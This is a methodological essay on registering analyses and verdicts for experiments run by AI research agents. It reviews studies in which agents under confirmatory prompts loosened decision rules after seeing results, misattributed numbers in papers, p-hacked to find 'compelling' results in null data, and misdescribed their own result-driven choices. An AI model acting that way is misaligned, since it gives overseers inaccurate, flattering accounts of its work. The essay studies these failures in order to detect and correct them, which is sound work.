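The share of a team's test results that were supportive explained only about a third of the deviance (a measure of variation for categorical outcomes) in the teams' conclusions, even though a team's conclusion should follow largely from its results. Breznau and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers interpret the same numbers differently.

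Mixed results probably explain part of this. Most teams ran at least 12 models, one for each combination of six policy questions and two measures of immigration. If three of the 12 are significant in the predicted direction, one team can call the hypothesis supported and another can reject it without either misreading a number.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the project tested several hypotheses, not one, because the policy questions range from jobs to pensions and housing. On that view, some teams disagreed about the question rather than the evidence. A decision rule also has to settle which hypothesis is being tested, for example by requiring significant results on at least four of the six policies.

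### An agent that changed its verdict but not its estimates

Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether a prompt could change the conclusion an agent draws from the same data. Claude Code and Codex each did the task 20 times with ordinary instructions and 20 times with a confirmatory prompt, which told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". Each run began with a written plan and ended with a written conclusion.

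| Ordinary instructions → confirmatory prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that concluded "support" | 2 → 18 of 20 | 3 → 5 of 20 |
| Average share of estimates significantly in the predicted direction | 18.7% → 26.0% | 23.4% → 24.7% |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 → 8 of 20 | 0 → 3 of 20 |

Claude Code went from rarely supporting the hypothesis to almost always supporting it, but its estimates moved so little that the confidence intervals for the two conditions overlapped. Even with the confirmatory prompt, only about a quarter of its estimates significantly supported the hypothesis.

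Codex's verdicts changed in only two more runs, which could easily be chance. But in five runs instead of one, it wrote a rule under which either measure of immigration was enough to support the hypothesis. Such a rule gives the hypothesis an extra way to pass, even though the significance threshold stays the same.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's shift to plans that left out a decision rule. Under the confirmatory prompt, at least 10 of the 12 plans without a rule led to a verdict of support, compared with 2 of 9 under ordinary instructions.

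Leaving rules out of the plans can't be the whole explanation, because the number of plans with a rule fell only from 11 to eight. Under the confirmatory prompt, 18 runs ended in support and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have ended in support. None of the 11 runs with a rule did under ordinary instructions. Some of the new rules were probably easier to satisfy, because fewer required a minimum number of significant results. Claude Code also quoted its registered rule less often, in only two conclusions under the confirmatory prompt compared with ten under ordinary instructions.

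In three runs, the agent openly departed from the criterion. In one, it decided after seeing its results that 16 of 18 effects in the predicted direction would count as support. In another, it disregarded the non-significant test that its plan required and used a looser count instead. In the third, it loosened the threshold to include a result with p = 0.10.

The agent was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence of deception. It also covers only one dataset, and only one of the two agents changed its verdicts much. With a milder prompt, which told the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy, supportive verdicts rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. Both changes could be due to chance.

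A reviewer could rerun every regression from the confirmatory condition, find each number correct, and still miss the problem. Locking the analysis code would have prevented it only if the locked program also produced the verdict.

### Wrong conclusions and slanted tone

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, removed the analysis altogether. They gave a language model a finished summary of some statistics and asked it to explain what the results showed. There were four summaries:

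- a real effect
- an apparent effect that the length of the responses explained (a confound)
- no effect, in a study with 120 observations
- no clear effect, in a study with only 24 observations

Each summary came with one of four instructions, which told the model to be neutral, be completely honest, look only for weaknesses, or look for any possible sign of significance. None of the instructions asked for a false statement. There were 30 responses for each combination, or 480 in total.

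A second language model, which had the correct interpretation, judged whether each response's substantive conclusion was wrong and, separately, whether its tone was more positive or negative than the results warranted. In the table, the first figure is the share with a wrong conclusion and the second is the share with a slanted tone.

| Data | Neutral | Honest | Look for significance | Look for weaknesses |
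|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% | 3% / 47% | 97% / 100% |
| Confound | 0% / 7% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 13% | 0% / 83% |
| No effect, large study | 0% / 0% | 0% / 7% | 0% / 90% | 7% / 100% |
| No clear effect, small study | 3% / 3% | 13% / 7% | 100% / 97% | 70% / 100% |

With neutral instructions, only one of 120 responses reached a wrong conclusion. When the model was told to look for weaknesses, it cast doubt on the real effect in 29 of 30 responses, citing problems such as the sample size or suspiciously uniform effects.

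The errors about the small study were subtler. When told to look for significance, the model usually described the result as a clean or credible null rather than claiming an effect, but 24 observations are too few to distinguish no effect from one that the study missed. In the comparison of A and B, the same error would be reporting "inconclusive" as "contradicted".

A response could state the correct conclusion in a slanted tone, which a check of the facts alone would miss. When the model looked for significance in the large study with no effect, all 30 conclusions were correct, but 90% of the responses had a slanted tone.

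Balani and Panda define a response as slanted in tone only if its conclusion is essentially correct, yet in some cells the judge labeled nearly every response both slanted in tone and wrong in its conclusion. The best evidence about tone therefore comes from the cells with few wrong conclusions. Balani and Panda do not name the model they tested or report comparing the judge with human readers. They also used only one summary of each of the four kinds, so the percentages may depend on details of those summaries.

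### What the program can write

The simplest protection is to have the program print the verdict, as the machine-readable tests of Lakens and DeBruine do. The author can go a step further and register one sentence for each possible verdict. For the comparison of A and B, these could be:

| Verdict | Registered sentence |
|---|---|
| Supported | "On [benchmark], A scored [lead] points higher than B on average ([interval]), over [number] pairs of runs." |
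| Inconclusive | "This experiment did not settle whether A scores higher than B on [benchmark]." |
| Contradicted | "On [benchmark], A's average lead over B is less than one point ([interval])." |

The author has to write all three sentences before knowing which one the article will use. The program then fills in the numbers and puts the right sentence in the abstract. The agent can write a discussion of it, but a reader can compare that discussion with the registered sentence.

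Generated text also prevents copying errors, which seem to be common in papers by agents. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined papers that nine agents had written about open research problems. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and found 53 reported results that the agents' files did not support. Only six of these had no source in the files, and the other 47 were real numbers from a different run, metric or condition.

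In one paper, the agent reported the baseline's score as the score of its new method. In another, it reported the result of a single seed as the average over three. One "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a log line showing that a step took 1.57 seconds. A reporting function that takes each number from a named result avoids these errors, provided the author has linked each name to the right result and tested the function on simulated data. The function should also print every registered outcome, including any that are missing.

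### What remains up to the writer

A program applies its decision rule even when the rule is bad. Suppose a larger experiment finds the same 0.8-point lead for A, but with an interval from 0.65 to 0.95. The p-value is now far smaller and the evidence that A is better than B is much stronger, but the verdict changes from "supported" to "contradicted" because the whole interval is below one point.

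There is a case for this, since the larger experiment shows that A's lead is too small to matter, while the smaller one did not settle whether it was. But many readers would find it strange that measuring the same lead more precisely reverses the verdict. The author could avoid this by counting the claim as supported only if the whole interval is above one point, or by reporting separately whether A is better and whether its lead is large enough to matter.

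The code also can't determine how far a result generalises. It can print the benchmark's name, but the writer decides whether the claim is about "this benchmark", "reasoning" or "language models". Writers can overgeneralise null results too. In one of the papers reviewed in Kirgis and colleagues' study, an agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

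Even when a paper includes a complete results table, its abstract can leave out important results. In the abstract of *Reporting Under Pressure*, for example, Balani and Panda describe wrong conclusions as concentrated in two of their 16 combinations, which had rates of 97% and 100%. They do not mention the combination with a rate of 70%, in which the model looked for weaknesses in the small study. The percentages imply 88 wrong conclusions in total, with 59 from the two highlighted combinations and 21 from the omitted one. The full table is in the paper, so they hid nothing, but someone who read only the abstract would underestimate how often a critical prompt distorts a report.

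Finally, the writer can decide not to report the result. Even if the program prints "inconclusive" and the runner publishes that output automatically, nobody has to write an article about it or cite it in the next one. If the registration is public, others can look for a report and discover that there isn't one.

### Checks on the finished text

A reviewer can start with the verdict, by applying the registered rule to the reported estimates and comparing the result with the title, abstract and conclusion. If the plan contains no rule, the verdict is the writer's own judgement, and the reviewer should treat it as such. Some other checks need only the article and the registration:

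- Count the registered outcomes and find each one in the article.
- For each general term in the main claim, such as "language models" or "reasoning", check whether the experiment covered more than one example.
- Where the article claims that there is no effect, check that the interval excludes every effect large enough to matter.

Checking the numbers in a paper requires the agent's files. Most misattributed values appear somewhere in those files, so searching for a reported value is not enough. In two of Alfaqeeh and colleagues' test samples, such a search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. They therefore built a program that compares the words around each number in the paper with the labels in the result files. The program then repeats the comparison with slightly altered numbers to check that the match is not a coincidence.

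Of the 85 numbers this program certified, 78 were correct. But it certified only about a third of the numbers that people could trace, so an uncertified number needs a closer look but is not necessarily wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, accepted nearly all the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two methods worked best together. Of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted in the part of the sample not used for tuning, 51 were correct.

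The reviewer should also compare the described method with the logs. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, an AI judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 52% of the relevant checks. One paper reported 400 rounds of training but the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. *Beyond the Text* (2026) proposes an automated audit that reads the code and runs it, because code can match the described method and still fail to produce the reported results.

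To check for slant, the reviewer can give the program's output to a person or model that hasn't seen the article and ask for a neutral description. The reviewer should then look more closely at any claim that appears only in the article. If an agent wrote the article, the reviewer should also ask for its full instructions, because an instruction to find support for the hypothesis may not be detectable from the estimates.

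## Choosing between a code commitment, a prose plan and later correction

Anyone who commissions an experiment from a research agent has to decide what the agent must register before it starts. This choice depends mostly on whether anyone knows what the data will look like and whether the agent is testing a claim or looking for one.

### Code for a known format and a fixed claim

The comparison of training methods A and B suits a code commitment. The agent's own system writes the run records, so their format is known, and the claim is already fixed. The agent can therefore write the whole program in advance.

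A prose plan for the same experiment would work only if its author thought of every decision, whereas a program fixes even the choices its author doesn't notice. Maziarz cites observers of a preregistered clinical trial in the Netherlands who found that the researchers made some decisions without considering any alternative.

### Prose for theory and unfamiliar data

Suppose an agent plans to study how a newly released model refuses requests, and nobody has seen its refusals yet. The agent can only guess how to parse them, and will probably rewrite most of its parser after opening the data. A long list of such amendments may reassure a reader less than a page of prose that gives the hypothesis, the reasons for it and a procedure for handling the unknown parts. The plan could specify that two raters will define the categories of refusal from the first 100 replies, which the final analysis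 will exclude.

Prose also matters more when the experiment is meant to test an explanation. Method A might beat B because it makes the training updates less noisy, or because it shows the model harder examples earlier. If noise is the reason, A's lead should shrink when each update averages over more examples. The program that compares A with B is the same either way, so researchers have to state in prose which explanation they are testing.

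Some work is hard to register in either form. The Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency* presents some reservations from a researcher who develops computational models of learning and decision-making about using preregistration to make such work transparent. An agent that builds a model by trial and error can't specify the final version in advance, but it can register the test that version has to pass.

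### Both, with a rule for conflicts

Most confirmatory experiments should have both analysis code and a short prose plan. A case in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) illustrates why the code needs a written statement of purpose. Claude, working as a research agent, designed, ran and wrote up the paper's experiments. In one of them it used the wrong data field, so 384 readings audited the wrong program. The automated checks correctly confirmed that the program was identical across conditions, but it was the wrong program in all of them. If a prose plan had stated which program each reading should show, a reviewer could have checked the readings against it.

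If the code and the prose plan disagree, a sensible rule is to let the code determine the registered result unless it contradicts a specific statement in the plan.

If the prose is vague, the agent should keep the program as committed. If vagueness were grounds for changing the code, an agent that disliked a result could point to an ambiguous phrase such as "failed runs" and declare the code a mistake. But if the prose clearly specifies A's score minus B's and the program computes B's minus A's, the program has a defect, and the agent should amend it as it would any other defect.

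A contradiction between the prose plan and the code is hardest to resolve when someone notices it only after seeing the results, and both versions are defensible but give different verdicts. The sentence and the code in Lakens and DeBruine's example would have given different verdicts if the data had come out differently. In such a case, the agent should treat neither verdict as confirmatory and run the experiment again on new data.

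### Correcting a p-value after an open search

Sometimes a researcher wants an agent to find whatever is most interesting in a new dataset. Fixing the analysis in advance would defeat the purpose, but the p-value from such a search means very little on its own.

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1 Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

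Their remedy uses the fact that researchers can reset an agent and run it again, which they can't do with a human analyst. If the agent would have chosen the same analysis however the result looked, its p-value is fine. If it tends to choose that analysis only when the result looks good, the p-value is too small. The method estimates the difference in five steps:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and hands over its program and its p-value, p.
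2. The researchers draw many random subsamples, typically a tenth of the data, and run the agent's program on each. A subsample is "favourable" if the program gives a p-value of p or less.
3. They run a fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, on some favourable subsamples and some unfavourable ones.
4. Each copy commits to its own analysis, then judges whether it matches the original, meaning the same statistical model and the same null hypothesis.
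5. The researchers calculate how much likelier the agent is to choose the analysis when the result is favourable.

The last quantity is the selection multiplier, λ:

λ = (chance of choosing the analysis when it looks favourable) / (chance of choosing it overall)

corrected p = λ × p

Suppose p is 0.02, and the copies choose the original analysis on 30% of the favourable subsamples and 10% of the others. If there is no true effect, a result this favourable occurs in 2% of datasets, so the overall chance of choosing the analysis is 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.104. Then λ = 0.30 / 0.104 ≈ 2.9, and the corrected p-value is 0.02 × 2.9 = 0.058, which is no longer significant. If the copies had chosen the analysis equally often on both kinds of subsample, λ would be 1 and the p-value would stay at 0.02.

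A correction doesn't always overturn the result. In one test, GPT-6-Luna had to write a brief on immigration and support for welfare. It tried six outcomes and led with the one that had the clearest negative estimate (p = 0.012). Copies of the agent chose that analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others, so λ was 2.42 and the corrected p-value was 0.030.

λ also differs between agents. On data from a well-known study of minimum wages in fast-food restaurants, it was between 1.7 and 2 for three GPT models, but almost exactly 1 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which usually declined to lead with the most significant result. Yet the same model reported a false finding in 74% of the simulated trials, so a lab can't measure λ once for a model and reuse it.

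### What the correction needs and costs

The correction assumes that the researcher chose the prompt without regard to the data and then left the agent alone. If the researcher reads a draft and asks for a different approach, the copies cannot reproduce that decision, so the correction doesn't account for it.

It also assumes stable selection, meaning that λ is about the same for a subsample as for the full dataset. This could fail if the agent responds to a weak pattern elsewhere in the full dataset that disappears in a tenth of the data. Running more copies would only measure the wrong λ more precisely.

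The remaining assumptions are more ordinary. The original test must be valid for an analysis fixed in advance, and the agent must describe its analysis accurately. The data must consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries, which excludes time series. The agent must also choose the same analysis often enough for the copies to repeat it, which is unlikely after a prompt like "find me something interesting".

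The table shows how often each test was significant at the 5% level when GPT-6-Luna did the search. For the fixed test, the affected outcome was named before the data were seen.

| Data | Agent's own p-value | Corrected | Fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
| Three real studies with a placebo treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% by design |
| Simulated trial, employment raised by 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
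| Simulated trial, employment raised by 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction removed nearly all the false positives. The 5.1% rate comes from only 99 datasets, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. In 19 of the 99, no copy chose the original analysis, so the method could not estimate λ and counted the result as not significant. These cases account for part of the low rate.

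Gunsilius and colleagues agree that specifying the whole analysis in advance would avoid the problem, but they object that it would give up the flexibility that makes agents useful and that people don't typically use agents that way. In their results, keeping that flexibility made the smaller effect harder to detect. The corrected test found it about half the time, and the fixed test nearly four times in five. This comparison overstates the fixed test's advantage, though, because that test named the right outcome, and one that named food insecurity would have found nothing.

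The method is also expensive. Most of these tests used 240 copies of the agent for each result, and the minimum-wage analysis used 3,000. Repeating a campaign like Athanor's 240 times would cost almost $3 million, so the method suits the analysis of existing data better than long experiments. It also wouldn't work for the comparison of A and B, because a tenth of ten pairs of runs is one pair.

An option that takes fewer resources is to ask the agent to correct for the number of tests it tried. In the minimum-wage analysis, GPT-6.1 Sol did this without being asked. It counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay method gave 0.053. But the count depended on the data, and copies of the same agent run on subsamples counted from 6 to 194 tests. In the simulated trials, the agents often put the correction where a hurried reader would miss it. The opening of the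 report included the corrected p-value for at most a quarter of the significant findings.

### Held-out data and many specifications

A held-out dataset is a simpler answer to the same problem. Someone other than the agent sets aside part of the data, and the agent searches the rest freely. The agent then locks one program, which runs once on the held-out data. The p-value needs no correction, because the agent chose the analysis without seeing those data.

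Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for the test. In the simulated employment trial, testing on half of the participants would give about 50% power for the smaller effect and 86% for the larger, very close to the power of the corrected test, and would take one run of the agent instead of 241. These figures assume that the agent still picks employment when it has only half the data to search, which it wouldn't always do. Gunsilius and colleagues consider splitting too restrictive, but it looks like the better choice for a large dataset. Replay is more attractive when there are few independent units, as with the 46 countries in the immigration data. If new data are easy to generate, neither is necessary, because the agent can test its finding on new seeds.

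Another option, which Bertran and colleagues recommend, is to report every reasonable specification. If A beats B under all 64 programs for comparing them, it doesn't matter which program the agent preferred, though an unlucky set of training runs could still make all 64 results misleading.

Someone also has to decide which specifications are reasonable. Gunsilius and colleagues discuss the "m-value", Miao and colleagues' measure of how extreme a result is compared with those from other agents that analyse the same data under different prompts. The immigration result was unremarkable, with an m-value of 0.23, even though the agent had partly selected it for its significance. Unlike λ, the m-value doesn't test whether the agent's choice depended on the result. It also changes if someone adds agents with more extreme instructions to the comparison.

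Varying only the analysis misses the disagreement that comes from experimental design. Maziarz cites a pooled analysis by Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) of 19 social science research projects, in which differences in experimental design mattered about as much as differences in analysis. An agent that can generate its own data should therefore vary the prompts and benchmarks as well as the statistics.

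### Objections to preregistration of either kind

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues reject the arguments that preregistration solves statistical problems, such as the error rate across many tests, and that it encourages researchers to think harder about their theories. They argue that what a test can reveal depends entirely on how well the statistical model represents the theory, and that better statistics won't strengthen a weak connection between the two. They also see little reason to expect registering a plan to produce a better theory.

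Wagenmakers, in *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*, agrees with almost all of that paper's main arguments but still defends preregistration as a practical tool against bias. He argues that strong theory might constrain the analysis well enough in a perfect world, but that in practice even astrophysicists need a firewall between the analyst and the data. Nosek, Beck and colleagues, in *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* (2019), similarly claim only that preregistration reduces flexibility that researchers don't notice. Donkin and Szollosi, in *Unpacking the Disagreement*, explain that by "redundant" they meant only that preregistration is not a sign of good science.

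These positions are mostly compatible. Locking the analysis code protects a test's error rate but doesn't make the test worth running. The objection therefore matters less for a practical question, such as whether A scores higher than B, than for a claim about why A scores higher. A lab that wants to explain the difference should put its effort into the prose plan.

Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Interpretablity and Credibility of Research Findings?*, doubts that readers need to know how an analysis was chosen, and questions what a dated plan adds if researchers give clear reasons for their current hypothesis and analysis. For agents, a dated plan adds a good deal, because an agent can write a persuasive reason for any of the 64 programs in seconds. In the immigration analysis, GPT-6-Luna described its search in its log as "not a result-driven decision", but in replays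 it chose its analysis more than twice as often when the result was favourable.

Maziarz makes a different objection, which applies even to a preregistration that leaves no choice open. Journals reward novel results, and results depend on small details of design and analysis, so researchers have a reason to register a design that they expect to give a new answer. He calls this "pre-hacking". For example, a team might make a drug look better by comparing it with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that imitates the drug's side effects. A field can therefore accumulate careful studies that contradict each other, even if every team follows its plan exactly.

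Agents make this much easier, because one lab can have 20 of them register 20 different designs. If there is no true effect and each design has the same 2.5% error rate as the program for A and B, at least one of the 20 would return "supported" about 40% of the time.

Maziarz accepts that an ideal preregistration improves the credibility of individual results, but he objects to the hope that it will solve the replication crisis. Public registrations also make part of the problem visible, since a reader who finds all 20 registrations can correct for them. They don't help with designs that the lab tried privately and never registered.

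Preregistration of either kind does little if nobody compares it with the article. Collins describes a 2023 paper by Protzko and colleagues that reported that 86% of attempts to replicate 16 new findings had succeeded, and credited this to practices such as preregistration. The paper stated that all its analyses were preregistered, but two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, found that the registration didn't mention the analysis behind the main claim. According to *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), the notebooks with the main results appeared about a year after the earlier ones.

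### No direct comparison of prose and code

A brief search found no controlled comparison of prose plans and code commitments, with either human researchers or agents, though a more thorough search might find one. The closest evidence concerns how detailed a plan is. Brodeur and colleagues (2024), whom Maziarz cites, compared economics field experiments registered with and without an analysis plan, and concluded that a sufficiently detailed plan can meaningfully reduce p-hacking. This fits the evidence that agents rarely reproduce an exact result without the original code, but neither finding shows how many false positives a code commitment would prevent.

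The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run with agents. Researchers could give them the description of the simulated employment trial and have half register a prose plan and half a program. They would then give all the agents data with no effects and ask for a compelling finding. If prose plans led to false positives in 20% of datasets and programs in 5%, about 75 datasets per group would give 80% power to detect the difference. Researchers should also count how many programs needed amendments once the data arrived, since prose plans might do better on that measure.

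### What to require

Until someone runs that experiment, these requirements rest on indirect evidence and judgement:

| Situation | What to require | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| A claim to test, with a known data format | A code commitment, plus a short prose plan with the hypothesis and reasons | The instrument is faulty, or the test is a poor one |
| A claim to test, with an unknown data format | A prose plan first, then a program that the agent writes on pilot or label-swapped data and locks before seeing the outcome | Choices made while writing the program depend on hints of the result |
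| A test of an explanation | A prose plan that names the results each rival explanation rules out, plus code for those comparisons | The theory is too loose to rule anything out |
| An open search, with a large dataset or cheap new data | A free search on one part, then one locked run on data the agent has not seen | The test has less power, or someone opens the held-out data early |
| An open search, with few independent units and a cheap agent | A fixed prompt, full logs and the replay correction | λ differs between the subsamples and the full data |
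| An open search that a person steers along the way | An "exploratory" label, and new data before any firm claim | Readers treat the finding as confirmed |
| Several equally defensible analyses | A registered list of specifications, with all results reported | The list omits an analysis that would disagree |
| Many agents working on one question | Public registration of every design, and a correction for their number | The lab leaves some attempts unregistered |
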